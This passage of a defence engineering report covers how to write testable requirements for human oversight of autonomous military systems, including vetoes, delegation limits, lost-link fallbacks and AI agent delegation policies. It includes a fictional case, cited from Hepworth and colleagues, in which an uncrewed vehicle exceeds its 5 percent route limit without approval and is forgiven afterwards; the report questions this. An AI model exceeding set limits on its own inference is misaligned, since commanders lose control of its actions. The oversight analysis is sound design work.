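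The two explanations are compatible, since a malfunction can begin in the software and still kill people because nobody at the console questions it. But they suggest different requirements. Hawley's account supports setting a detection rate for crews and training them to reach it. The other account supports limiting how often the software may mistake an aircraft for a missile, and involving users in its development. A buyer should want both, particularly because a crew with seconds to act can't be expected to correct a machine that is often wrong.

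On both accounts, supervision is also hard to add later. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American policy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once the military has fielded a system. It recommends certification before the government awards a contract, so that officials can review the relevant design choices. "Largely" leaves room for better training, which the Army thought worth pursuing after 2003 and which may have helped. But training can't give an operator ten extra seconds or data that the system never collected.

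### What the requirement should name

For the supply drones, a program office could replace "a person shall supervise each delivery" with five requirements. The numbers are again invented.

| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Response time | In at least 95 percent of attempts, the operator's veto reaches the drone within 17 seconds of the alert |
| Detection rate | Operators veto at least 95 percent of releases over an occupied drop zone, and no more than 2 percent of releases over an empty one |
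| Systems per person | Operators meet both limits with three drones each, including when two alerts coincide, with no helpers beyond the listed crew |
| Training | Operators in the trial are ordinary soldiers who have completed only the standard course |
| Lost link | If the drone has had no contact with the operator for two seconds when the release is due, it keeps its load and flies home |

The limit on unnecessary vetoes is needed because an operator could otherwise achieve a perfect detection rate by stopping every delivery. Testers should also make occupied drop zones rare. If every third picture contains a person, operators will look for one, and testers will probably learn little about how well operators would spot someone on the 200th delivery of a quiet month.

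Even if operators never fail, testers need 59 trials to be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is at least 95 percent, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Those trials also have to include a range of operators, because 59 successes by one person would show only that person's ability. No program can repeat this for every combination of weather, workload and crew. Crandall and Cummings (2007) therefore looked for measures that could be taken in a few conditions and used to predict how people and robots would perform together in untested ones.

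Pilling recommended that autonomous systems log their decisions, and what led to them, in a "blackbox" with a common time base. If the operator's display and controls were also logged on that time base, testers could see whether a late veto was caused by the communications link, the display or the operator.

The training requirement should cover the machine's mistakes as well as its controls. In 2012 the Defense Science Board wanted training techniques that explicitly build trust in autonomous systems, because operators' lack of trust was holding the technology back. The Patriot crews, by contrast, trusted their system too much. A course that includes wrong identifications and shows operators when to expect them would address both problems better than one that only demonstrates how well the system works.

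The lost-link requirement matters most under management by exception, because silence could mean either that the operator agrees or that the radio has failed. Automatic return to base after a loss of contact was already proven in 2012, according to the Defense Science Board, though the military underused it. The drone should also confirm each veto it receives. Otherwise, an operator whose veto was lost would believe they had stopped the release, and might turn to the next drone while the pallet was falling.

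## Specifying collaboration between people and machines

In the mine-search example, the allocation table assigns judging sonar contacts during the search to "both", meaning that the boat's software marks contacts and an operator judges them. The entry doesn't specify what information the boat and the operator must exchange, so the requirements for collaboration have to specify it. The operator needs more than a contact's position to judge it, and the boat needs to receive the operator's answer before it can go back for another look.

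### Coactive Design

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) sets out a method for finding such exchanges. Designers break a job into steps and list the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that each step requires. They then name one party as the performer and the others as possible supporters, and give each party a colour.

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
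| Green | Can do the step | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do only part of it | Has to supply the missing part |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

The designers repeat the exercise with a different performer, since a step may go better with the roles reversed. The colours distinguish "hard" dependencies, where the step fails without help, from "soft" ones, where help would only improve it. A remark such as "it has started to rain" meets a soft dependency. Johnson and colleagues suspected that handling soft dependencies well often separates great teams from good ones.

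For each dependency they choose to support, the designers work out what each party must be able to see of the other's status and of the task (observability). They also work out what each must be able to expect of the other when planning its own actions (predictability), and how each can change what the other does, whether by an order, a suggestion or a warning (directability). They aim to provide just enough of each, because too much information can also be a problem.

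Finally, the designers choose displays, messages and software to meet these needs, and check how each choice affects the other steps, because a solution often creates a new dependency. For example, a blind person who gets a guide dog for navigation now needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

### A sonar contact, step by step

Three rows for the mine-search boat might look like this, with the software as performer and the operator as supporter. The ratings are invented.

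| Step | Software | Operator | What they need from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find objects on the seabed | Yellow: misses some half-buried ones | Yellow: can spot some of those | The operator sees unmarked pictures too, and can add a mark |
| Judge whether a contact may be a mine | Orange: measures it, but can't tell a mine from an oil drum | Orange: has to make the judgment | The operator sees the picture and the measurements, and knows how long the boat will wait |
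| Take a second look from another angle | Green: plans and steers the pass | Green: can pick the contacts worth the time | The operator can order the pass, and knows what it will do to the search |

Each row leads to a requirement on a different part of the system:

- **Display:** "The display shall show the sonar picture of every strip, including strips without marks, and shall let the operator add a mark."
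- **Messages:** "Within 60 seconds of marking a contact, the boat shall send its picture, position and measured size, and the time by which it needs an answer."
- **Software:** "When the operator orders a second look, the software shall show the new track and the added search time before the boat turns, and shall cancel the pass on command."

The second requirement makes the boat depend on an answer that may not come. Johnson and colleagues described an earlier robot, built by Terrence Fong, that sent its operator a picture of an obstacle and asked whether it could drive through. If nobody replied in time, the robot decided for itself. The boat's software can't judge a contact on its own, so if no reply comes, it should store the contact and carry on, as it does when the link fails.

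Reversing the roles in the second row makes the operator the performer and the software the supporter. Both are rated yellow, the operator because tired people make mistakes and the software because it can compare the contact with last month's survey of the same channel. The display should then hide the software's assessment until the operator has entered their own, which would limit automation bias but take a few more seconds per contact.

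### The evidence from a robot contest

Johnson and colleagues used the method in DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge in 2013, as part of a team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. Operators controlled a simulated humanoid robot remotely, with a network delay of at least half a second. The robot had to cross rough ground, drive a car, and attach a hose to a spigot and turn a valve. Teams attempted five versions of each task, with 30 minutes for each attempt. DARPA limited bandwidth to encourage teams to automate, but the Florida team accepted the penalty for sending more data.

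It won with 52 of 60 points. The runner-up among the 26 teams scored 39.

The hose task shows how the table affected the design. The robot could not check its own grip, but the team still tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful one and replaying it as a script, which left the operator no chance to check the grip either. After "many frustrating failures", the team let the operator step through the script, and later also change, repeat or skip steps. In the five hose runs of the contest, the operator used 50 scripts, half of them without intervening. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered every time.

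The team also kept an old joint-by-joint control for the arm. Only 1 percent of arm commands used it, but the team would have failed three of the five runs without it. A requirements writer who cut rarely used controls to save money could easily have removed it.

Some steps did not allow collaboration. With a half-second delay, an operator can do little to help a robot keep its balance, so the team worked hard to make the walking software reliable. The team put no effort into software to recognise the hose, because the operator could do that easily.

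The contest doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because teams differed in their programmers, operators and walking software, and nobody entered the same robot with the collaboration removed. The grasping script comes closest to a comparison, but Johnson and colleagues gave no failure rate for the early version. They also conceded that a creative designer could have invented the same controls without Coactive Design.

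### Military requirements

In *USMC Vertical Takeoff and Landing Aircraft* (2022), Drake, Gatlin and three other US Army officers at the Naval Postgraduate School applied the method to a Marine Corps mission. A crewed aircraft launches a drone to find targets, then hands control of it to a ground station. They made the drone the performer and the aircraft and station its supporters, and labelled requirements O, P or D according to the need they served.

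The labels don't make a requirement testable. Under one label, the drone must have "a high automation level able to respond at the same speed as humans". This specifies neither a function nor a response time, and it brings back the levels that the Defense Science Board wanted to abandon. The officers' plan for lost communications is much better because testers could check it quickly. The drone tries four links for 20 seconds each and returns to base after 80 seconds without a connection.

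Drake and colleagues also noticed how much human crews leave unspoken on the radio. Crews repeat a message back to show that they have received and understood it. Network software confirms receipt automatically, but people don't see the confirmation, and it doesn't show that anyone has understood the message. Designers therefore have to specify a read-back between person and drone. The officers had to infer the need for backup links because the table did not explicitly identify it, and their hardest task was collecting the data to fill in the table.

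A program can also start from a catalogue of reusable requirements. In *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) turned published research into general requirements. Most of the team worked at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. In *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, McDermott, Walker and colleagues explained that military acquisition was not applying this research systematically, and that they hoped presenting it as requirements would remove a barrier to its use.

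The guide has ten themes, including observability, predictability, directability, directing the operator's attention, and calibrated trust, which means knowing when to rely on the machine.

Engineers can't copy these requirements directly into a contract. One requires the system to direct attention "with enough time to allow the operator to intervene effectively", so somebody has to calculate that time for each system. McDermott and colleagues also warned that the requirements may contradict one another, because no single system needs them all. For example, one forbids the system to stop an operator who thinks it necessary to exceed normal limits, while another requires the system to keep itself safe when it receives incorrect information. If an operator with a faulty chart orders the mine-search boat into shallow water, the boat can't satisfy both.

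To adapt the catalogue, engineers interview at least three to five people who work in each role, for about 90 minutes each. They sort the notes by theme and write requirements for their system. The themes also serve as a checklist for existing designs. One example in the guide is a 2017 evaluation of Advanced IMPACT, software for directing several uncrewed vehicles through preset "plays". A progress bar let operators see what the software was working on. However, plays that the software started by itself appeared on the screen without explanation, and the operator had to find out why. Vehicles with failed sensors carried on until the operator noticed.

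Coactive Design produces requirements that fit one task, but only for dependencies the designers have thought of. The catalogue covers more but isn't specific to any task. It would make sense to fill in the table first and then check it against the ten themes. For the mine-search boat, this check would show that none of the three requirements above requires the display to alert the operator to a new contact.

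### Comparing the team with its members

Even a complete set of such requirements doesn't guarantee that the operator and the software will find more mines together than either would alone. Suppose the operator alone finds 80 percent of the mines in a set of recordings, and the software alone finds 85 percent. If the operator searches every picture and the team then adds the software's marks, they miss only the mines that both overlooked:

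1 − (0.20 × 0.15) = 97 percent

If the operator looks only at contacts the software has marked, both have to recognise a mine for the team to find it:

0.85 × 0.80 = 68 percent

The same person and software could therefore do much better or much worse as a team, depending on how they divide the work. Both results assume that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the software's, but a half-buried mine is probably hard for both, which would bring the two figures closer together. The first arrangement also takes longer and produces more false alarms.

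A trial should therefore test the operator alone, the software alone and the two together, on comparable recordings with the same time limit. The requirement could be that the team finds at least 90 percent of the mines, and more than either finds alone, with a cap on false alarms. A standard test plan may not include this comparison. Wojton, Vickers and colleagues wrote in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (2021), a briefing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, that teams of people and the advanced machines the Pentagon was then developing had never undergone test and evaluation.

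### Oversight of generative AI

Collaboration can also leave it unclear who is responsible for a result. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, proposed a method for finding such gaps in software built around generative AI, meaning models that produce text or other content. It has four steps:

1. Classify the system by how often people can intervene and how much of its reasoning they can see. Rating each as high or low gives four patterns.
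2. Classify each person by their authority and by how they deal with the system. The five common roles are operator, reviewer, coordinator, maintainer and auditor.
3. Pair the system's pattern with each role and look up the likely gap in a table of 20 combinations.
4. Turn each gap into requirements, using an established method such as setting goals and looking for obstacles to them.

The worked example is a software assistant that suggests changes to legal contracts. A paralegal approves the suggestions but can't see the reasoning behind them, and so is responsible for changes they have little means of checking. The resulting requirements are that the software must show its sources and its confidence, and that the paralegal must check the evidence before approving a change.

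To evaluate the method, 24 people, 17 of them computer science students, wrote requirements for two hospital systems. They used an ordinary method for one system and the new method for the other. Two experts then rated the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them.

| Quality | Ordinary method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Clear links from gaps to requirements | 3.67 | 4.46 |
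| Completeness | 3.63 | 3.67 |
| Traceable reasoning process | 3.79 | 3.71 |
| Overall | 3.71 | 3.88 |

The new method produced tidier requirements but hardly more complete ones, and completeness matters most if the concern is a missing safeguard. The method took only a minute and a half longer on average. Mao and colleagues switched the hospital systems between two groups, but according to their description everyone used the ordinary method first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. They acknowledged that nobody had yet tried the method in a real industrial project.

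Parts of the method should carry over to military systems. If the mine-search software gives no reasons for its marks and the operator can only accept them, the operator will have the same problem as the paralegal, according to the table of gaps. Letting the operator see the evidence for a mark and reject or change it would address this. But the method rates human control only as high or low and does not measure time in seconds, and the hospital scenarios involved no enemy or broken radio links. A military team could use the method to identify who lacks the means to do their job, then use a time budget and the allocation table for the rest.

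### The cost of working together

Every exchange between people and machines takes up bandwidth, screen space and someone's attention, so even helpful messages can become a burden. *Runtime Advocates* (Hernandez and Cleland-Huang, 2025) presents a prototype that gives supervisors of emergency-response drones advice on safety, ethics and regulations as conditions change. Some of its sample messages contain the program's internal variable names in the middle of sentences, which a supervisor would have to read past while a drone's battery runs down.

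One reply is that the dependence exists whether or not anyone specifies it. When the contest robot replayed a script, it still couldn't check its grip, and the operator who could have checked was no longer involved. Similarly, a navy that leaves the exchange of sonar pictures out of its requirements will still need a person to tell mines from oil drums, and that person will have to improvise.

This is convincing for hard dependencies, though designers can sometimes remove one by improving the machine. It is much weaker for soft dependencies, which are optional by definition. A buyer can reasonably decline a feature that saves the operator a few seconds if it requires another screen and an hour more training. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that they had not directly addressed how to control the overhead of joint activity. In their contest the overhead seems to have been modest, since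 the winning team still saved more bandwidth than five of the nine ranked teams.

The objection about responsibility is harder to answer. When the operator and the software both contribute to a wrong judgment, each contribution may look reasonable by itself. Specifying the exchanges between them helps investigators find out what went wrong, but it doesn't determine who should be held responsible. Mao and colleagues noted that organisations can shift liability for AI errors onto a designated human reviewer even when the documentation is transparent.

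Requirements can at least separate providing evidence from making the decision. On an autonomous boat, for example, the software and the operator can both supply evidence about a contact, but the operator should decide how to label it. The boat's log should record the label each of them gave, what the operator's display showed, and how long the operator had to decide. If the operator had four seconds and a blurred picture, the log would point to the responsibility of the people who approved that arrangement.

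## Specifying delegated decisions

The mine-search boat's allocation table leaves the system to decide how to steer and which pattern to follow during the search. The table's only entry for each decision is the word "system", which doesn't give a programmer enough to implement it. The table also doesn't limit how long the boat may keep changing its pattern or in what sea conditions, so nobody could use it to show that the boat had exceeded its authority. A requirement that delegates a decision has to state the limits of that authority and when it ends.

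### The parts of a delegation

A complete statement of delegation has eight parts, shown here for the search pattern with invented figures.

| Part | Search pattern |
|---|---|
| Decision | Change the order, spacing or direction of the search strips |
| Who delegates it | The team leader, before each launch |
| Conditions | The current is below 1.5 knots, the sonar works, and the boat knows its position to within 10 metres |
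| Limits | Inside the marked channel (place), for six hours after launch (time), for strips on tonight's list (object) |
| Information required | A chart less than 24 hours old and the other two boats' patterns |
| When the authority lapses | After six hours, when a condition fails, or when the team leader withdraws it |
| What happens then | The boat stops searching, goes to an agreed waiting point and asks for instructions |
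| What the boat reports | The new pattern and the reason for it, to the operator and team leader, within 60 seconds |

The statement names a person because someone must be able to renew or withdraw the authority. The conditions concern the surroundings and the boat's equipment, while the required information is what the boat needs to use its authority sensibly. Even with a working sonar and a gentle current, a boat may search a strip that another boat has just finished if it doesn't have that boat's search pattern. Requirements writers can easily forget to specify what the boat should do after the authority lapses. A boat that stops when its six hours are up might end up in a ferry's path.

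Weapon designers have used limits of place, time and object for decades. Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, described several American examples in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy introduced in 1979, sat anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. Its designers limited the object by making it ignore surface ships, and the crews of friendly submarines knew where the minefields were and avoided them.

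The limits can also depend on one another. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s flew to a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing, searched the area that the ship could have reached since launch. A ship making 30 knots can travel 15 nautical miles in any direction in half an hour, so that area is about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour it is four times as large. A requirement that extends the time limit for such a weapon therefore also enlarges the area in which it may find the wrong ship.

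### Rewriting a vague requirement

Suppose a draft contract for the mine-search boat requires that "the vessel shall operate autonomously with human oversight", and the navy has also decided to equip the boat for neutralisation, which means destroying a mine by placing an explosive charge beside it. The navy's lawyers would have to decide whether weapons policy covers the charge. Six requirements could replace the quoted requirement.

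| Subject | Requirement | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Route change inside the area | When another vessel blocks a strip, the boat shall change its pattern without waiting for approval and send the new pattern to the operator and team leader within 60 seconds | Testers block a strip in 60 runs. The boat replans every time, and both people receive the pattern in time in at least 57 runs |
| Route change outside the area | The boat shall not leave its assigned area without the team leader's approval, except to avoid a collision | In 60 runs with a shorter route outside the boundary and no reply from the team leader, the boat stays inside every time |
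| Contact classification | The boat shall mark possible mines. Only the operator shall label a marked contact harmless | After a trip with 200 marked contacts and no link, the recording contains all 200, each labelled "unjudged" |
| Expiry | Six hours after launch, or when the current reaches 1.5 knots, the boat shall stop searching within one minute and go to the waiting point | Testers create each condition 20 times, half of them without a link, and the boat complies every time |
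| Lost link | After ten minutes without contact, the boat shall break off by itself if it has an engine fault. Otherwise it shall continue until its authority lapses | Without a link, the boat turns back within a minute of the ten-minute mark in all 20 runs with a simulated fault, and in none of 20 without one |
| Neutralisation | The boat shall not arm a charge until the mission commander approves that contact. Each approval covers one contact and lapses after ten minutes or when the link fails | No charge arms in 299 trials with a missing, expired or mismatched approval. At least 57 of 60 arm after a valid one |

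The neutralisation test needs more trials than the others because its failures can kill people. By the calculation used for the supply drones' vetoes, 299 trials without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the boat would wrongly arm a charge in less than 1 percent of such cases. Many navies would consider 1 percent far too high. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, so testers would have to run most of them in simulation or with dummy charges. The pass condition has a second half because a boat that never armed anything would otherwise pass.

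The classification requirement still delegates an easily overlooked decision to the software, which is whether to mark an object at all. If the software doesn't mark an object, it has in effect treated it as harmless, no matter who has the right to label marked contacts. The designers set the threshold for marking when they tune the software, so the contract should also specify what share of mines the boat has to mark.

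### Preset rules and plays

People can express a delegation in several ways, and each way leaves something different to the machine.

Warship crews delegate air defence through preset rules. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes Aegis as a centralised, automated command and weapons control system that covers everything "from detection to kill". Its radar can track more than 100 targets. The crew governs the system's automatic responses with rules called doctrine statements, which pair conditions with a response. An invented example is, "If an unidentified object within 20 kilometres approaches the ship at more than 300 metres per second and below 50 metres, engage it automatically."

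*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for manuals on ship combat systems, describes a similar arrangement without naming Aegis. Crews enter doctrine by hand to adjust and select the system's automatic reactions to threats. The specification also requires the manuals to describe what the combat system can and can't do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes, and to give information that helps crews develop their ship's doctrine.

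A preset rule leaves the computer to measure the object, check it against the conditions and carry out the response. As with Phalanx, the computer will respond even if the object is friendly. The crew can predict the response as long as the measurements are right, which makes such rules relatively easy to test. According to Work, operators can override Aegis in its automatic mode and quickly return it to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are in the area.

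A preset rule for the mine-search boat might be, "If a vessel blocks a strip for five minutes, skip the strip and return to it at the end." This works for a passing fishing boat. But if a barge anchors across the channel for the night, the mine-search boat will keep returning to the same strip, because the rule doesn't cover a vessel that stays.

Miller and Parasuraman (2007) proposed a more flexible form in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*. A supervisor calls a named plan, as a coach calls a play, and adds as much or as little detail as they want. The supervisor and the software share a model that breaks each task into smaller ones, so the supervisor can give instructions about the whole task or any part of it. They described a prototype called Playbook for planning uncrewed aircraft missions.

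The team leader for the mine-search boats might call "search channel" and add only that the boats must finish by 4 a.m. If a ferry is due at midnight, the leader could also set the order in which the boats search the strips. The software decides whatever the leader leaves open. The amount of delegation can therefore change with every call, so testers need to try each play with very few instructions and with many.

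Somebody still has to write the plays, and the contract has to specify who may call them. A requirement that only a person may call a play, or that the software must give a reason for calling one, would have prevented the unexplained plays that Advanced IMPACT's operators encountered.

### Advance directives and mission orders

Both preset rules and plays assume that a person is nearby. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) covers systems that people can't usefully supervise while they run, because the systems act too fast (as in cyber defence) or too slowly (as in months of undersea surveillance), or because there are too many of them. Devitt proposed that a commander sign an "advance control directive" before deployment. The idea is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide.

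Most of the work goes into planning. The commander works with lawyers, engineers and experts in simulation and operations to simulate the mission at a speed people can follow, such as by slowing down a cyber attack that would take milliseconds or speeding up a long voyage. They use the simulation to work out which options the system may choose and what should trigger each one. During the mission, the system compares its surroundings with the scenarios in the directive, carries out the authorised response, and gives the commander a record when communications return.

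Devitt suggested nine items for the directive:

- a general description of the system
- the surroundings and weather it needs
- the missions it may carry out, with their limits
- legal and other governance rules
- the commander's goals, values and tolerance for risk
- who is responsible for which functions
- safety procedures
- how to deal with a damaged vehicle
- what the system records

The directive leaves the machine to recognise which of the planned situations it is in. This can be the hardest part, since a machine that mistakes one scenario for another will carry out an authorised response at the wrong time. Devitt's list includes several things that the eight-part statement lacks, notably the recovery of a damaged vehicle. But it has no separate item for when the authority lapses, although Devitt intended the directive to cover a specified period. A navy that adopted the idea should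 add one. (Devitt noted that Australia, her main example, had made no commitment to it.)

Mission orders leave much more to the machine. Under mission command, which many Western armed forces say they follow, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits, and lets them work out how. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to machines, borrowing Devitt's term but basing it on military doctrine instead of medical directives.

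A fictional evacuation illustrates how a commander can specify delegated decisions. Enemy fire has wounded a soldier, and aircraft can't come. The commander tells an uncrewed ground vehicle to take the soldier to surgery, and the vehicle proposes three routes. The commander chooses a partly covered one and adds three instructions: put concealment ahead of speed, report at once if the risk of detection rises above normal limits, and send a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 percent to the travel time.

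The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 percent, and informs the commander. Then it comes to a fallen tree. The only workable detour adds 7 percent, so the vehicle sends a message, but the message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it afterwards.

Hepworth and colleagues presented this as the disciplined initiative a commander would expect from a human team. But the commander never specified what the vehicle should do if it needed approval and couldn't get it, so the vehicle inferred this from the purpose of the mission. Nor did the commander specify whether the time lost to the dust counted towards the 5 percent. Without these details, a tester couldn't say whether the vehicle had passed or failed. One more sentence in the order would have settled this: "If you can't reach me within one minute, you may add up to 15 percent."

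In the chapter, Hepworth and colleagues also reassessed which principles of mission command apply to machines. Bunker had earlier answered "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. They changed all four to "yes", provided that understanding means functional confidence in the machine and that initiative stays within set bounds. They kept Bunker's "no" for mutual trust, because a machine can't trust its commander. Their evidence includes the fictional vehicle's success, which they wrote into the story. They acknowledged that a real system would need the commander's intent in a form it can act on, and that shared understanding between people and machines remains an open research problem.

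A mission order for the mine-search boats might be, "Make the channel safe for the convoy by dawn, and don't let anyone see you." The software would have to decide whether to leave a strip unsearched or risk being seen by a passing fishing boat. A human crew could draw on years of shared training to make that choice. Until a navy can show that software makes such choices reliably, preset rules or plays are better for decisions that could sink a ship.

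### CNA's 565 questions

Whichever form the buyer uses, somebody has to think of the conditions and limits. In Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study from the US Navy's research centre CNA, the buyer can start from 565 questions about risk. (A form at the front of the study gives the number as 559.)

The CNA team read almost 200 documents by governments, armed forces, academics and campaigners, including groups that want to ban autonomous weapons. They also covered civilian technologies such as self-driving cars and facial recognition. The team collected 4,641 concerns, then removed duplicates, concerns that autonomy hadn't introduced, and anything that nobody could measure, test or act on. They phrased the rest as questions, sorted them into 13 groups, and asked experts from defence organisations to comment.

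Several groups of questions correspond to parts of a delegation statement. One question on legal accountability is whether only the people accountable for a system can physically hand a decision over to it. The questions on mission duration and geographic extent concern limits of time and place, and those on operational audit logs concern what the system records. The questions also list several possible responses to a loss of command and control: continue with the last instruction, hold course or loiter, return to base, call for instructions over an emergency channel, or self-destruct.

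A program manager discards the questions on the list that don't apply and turns the rest into "shall" statements. "Can the system recognise a Red Cross?" becomes "The system shall recognise a Red Cross." The manager then classifies each statement as a threshold requirement, which the system must meet, or an objective requirement, which is desirable but not essential. If the program can't afford a threshold requirement, the manager has to find more money, relax the requirement and accept the risk, or stop the program. Military commanders inherit any risk that remains, and can use the same questions as a checklist before a mission.

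CNA wanted the Pentagon to make features that enable ethical use a mandatory "key performance parameter", the category for a system's most critical attributes. It designed this proposal for the requirements process that the Pentagon ordered dismantled in 2025. The questions don't depend on that process, so a program office can still use them.

Converting the questions into requirements is harder than it looks. "The system shall recognise a Red Cross" specifies no distance, lighting or success rate, so it isn't testable yet. Some questions also become dangerous if converted mechanically. One question in the command and control group is whether the system can, without a person's validation, engage a new target that isn't on any planned list. As a "shall" statement, this would require the system to attack targets that nobody had approved. Only a careful reader will notice that the requirement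 should instead prohibit the system from engaging such targets without validation.

Stumborg and colleagues didn't rank the questions, because each question's importance depends on the mission. They pointed out that the number of documents mentioning a concern is a poor guide to its importance. Only two of the documents, for example, mentioned whether a system can recognise an act of surrender. This is a good reason for not ranking the questions, but without a ranking, a program office has 565 questions and no suggestion of where to start. The list is most useful for catching omissions in an existing draft of a delegation statement.

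### A delegation policy for AI agents

Software engineers have begun to work on the same problem for AI agents, programs that plan a task and carry it out through other software. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) write that developers currently bury decisions about an agent's authority in its prompts, tool descriptions and run-time settings. They propose two documents to bring those decisions into the requirements.

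In the first document, the team must explain why the task needs an agent rather than simpler software, and commit in advance to a measurable benefit. In the paper's main example, an agent that prepares hospital patients for discharge, the benefit is a reduction of at least 20 percent in delays and medication errors over 90 patients. Without such a commitment, a team could always find a reason afterwards to call the agent a success.

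The second document, the Agentic Delegation Policy, has six parts:

1. **Purpose:** the goal, how to recognise success, and when the agent must stop.
2. **Authority:** what the agent may do, and with how much oversight.
3. **Information and memory:** which sources it may trust, and what it may remember and for how long.
4. **Coordination:** when it must ask a question, hand over the task or refer a conflict to a person.
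5. **Assurance:** the checks, logs and attack tests it needs.
6. **Evolution:** what the team must retest when the model or its tools change.

The authority part divides actions into three tiers. The hospital agent may read a patient's chart by itself. It may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician has to approve them. It may never sign a discharge order, whatever instructions it receives. It must also stop under certain conditions, such as when it can't resolve missing chart data within two hours.

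The policy forbids the agent from using certain tools together, even if it may use each one separately. A similar rule would be useful for the mine-search boat, which might have permission to dim its lights to save power and to hold its position in the channel. Doing both at night could cause a collision.

Military users would have to change the tiers. The paper assigns each action a fixed tier, but the boat's authority to break off its search depends on whether the link works. The paper also gives irreversible, high-stakes changes as an example of what an agent may never do. Under a strict reading, the boat could not detonate a charge even with the mission commander's approval.

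Arora and colleagues developed the proposal in consultation with two senior practitioners and illustrated it with the hospital agent and a program that reviews code. Nobody has yet tested it in the field, and the authors called for validation on real systems as the next step. The hospital policy refers conflicts to a clinician after "N" attempts but gives no value for N, and a hospital would find it hard to agree on one.

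### Situations nobody wrote down

All of these methods require people to write limits before they know what will happen. Suppose the mine-search boat detects a life raft 200 metres outside its assigned area. The requirement lets it cross the boundary to avoid a collision, but not to help anyone. Devitt raised a similar case, asking whether an autonomous vessel should reveal its position to help a stranded boat. The navy can add an exception for life rafts, but it cannot anticipate every case.

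Experience in medicine suggests that better planning won't solve this. Devitt acknowledged considerable evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations cover enough possibilities. She replied that machines differ from patients because designers can restrict a machine to a few functions and it can't revise its instructions. Both points are true, but a machine that can't revise its instructions will also keep following bad ones.

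One remedy is to set narrower limits so that the machine meets fewer surprises, but this also makes it less useful. If the current reaches 1.5 knots on one night in ten but 1 knot on four nights in ten, the navy would lose three more nights of searching in every ten by lowering the boat's limit to 1 knot. The US military faced this problem with LOCAAS, a small weapon designed to search an area of 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers. According to Work, it passed its tests, but defence leaders never fielded it because they feared it would attack the wrong things, especially over larger areas or longer missions. A smaller search area would have reduced that risk, but also the chance of finding a launcher that had moved.

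Expiry limits how long a mistaken assumption can do harm. If a boat's authority lapses every two hours instead of every six, it can't follow an outdated plan for more than two hours. But the team leader has to renew that authority twice a night for each of three boats. If the link is down at one renewal in ten, and the failures are independent, there is a 47 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁶) that at least one boat will abandon a search that was going well. With six renewals a night, the team leader could also start approving them without looking.

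The machine can also return the decision to a person when it meets something outside its limits. This is the best protection against surprises, because a person can recognise a life raft without a rule about life rafts. But it requires a working link and someone with enough time and information to decide, so it brings back the staffing that delegation was supposed to save. Work noted that a data link could have solved the problem with LOCAAS, but it would have raised the cost and given an enemy something new to attack.

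When a delegation expires or a decision returns to a person, the machine needs a fallback while it waits, and people must choose that in advance too. Holding position is safe in a quiet bay but dangerous in a shipping lane, and an aeroplane can't do it at all. Having to choose in advance weakens these remedies only somewhat, because the fallback has to be tolerable in nearly every situation, not the best response to each. A waiting point outside the channel would probably be tolerable for the mine-search boat.

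The evacuation vehicle has no acceptable fallback, since the soldier could die while it waits beside the tree. Its commander has to give it more freedom, and Hepworth and colleagues are right that a rigid limit would be a mistake. But the order should specify which limits may be relaxed, by how much and under what conditions, so the vehicle doesn't have to infer this from the commander's intent. The mine-search boat's team leader might allow it ten extra minutes to finish a strip when the link is down. The ban on arming a charge without approval should never be relaxed, because the navy can come back for the mine the next night.

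## From decision allocation to software architecture

The requirements for the mine-search boat forbid it to arm a charge without the mission commander's approval, and software has to enforce that rule. Some part of it must store the approval, check that it applies to the mine in front of the boat, and block the command if it doesn't. The Defense Science Board wrote in 2012 that the software of an autonomous system "embodies the designed limits" on what people delegate to the computer. Designers therefore have to decide first whether the software that makes a decision will run on the vehicle or somewhere else, and then where to put each limit.

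### Computing power or radio links

The National Research Council wrote in 2005 that a highly autonomous vehicle needs more processing, sensing and self-monitoring, but less communication and fewer people to operate and support it. A vehicle with little autonomy depends on its communications. Designers who run out of computing power on the vehicle often move some of the software elsewhere, which puts more load on the radio link.

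Suppose an army has four supply drones flying at the same time. In a video design, each drone sends continuous video of its drop zone, and an operator must approve the release. In a status design, software on the drone checks the drop zone, and the drone sends only status messages. I assume 0.2 megabits per second (Mbps) per drone for command and control data in both designs, because the National Research Council gave a typical rate of a few hundred kilobits per second. The video adds 2 Mbps per drone, a figure invented for this example.

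- Video design: 4 × (0.2 + 2.0) = 8.8 Mbps
- Status design: 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 Mbps

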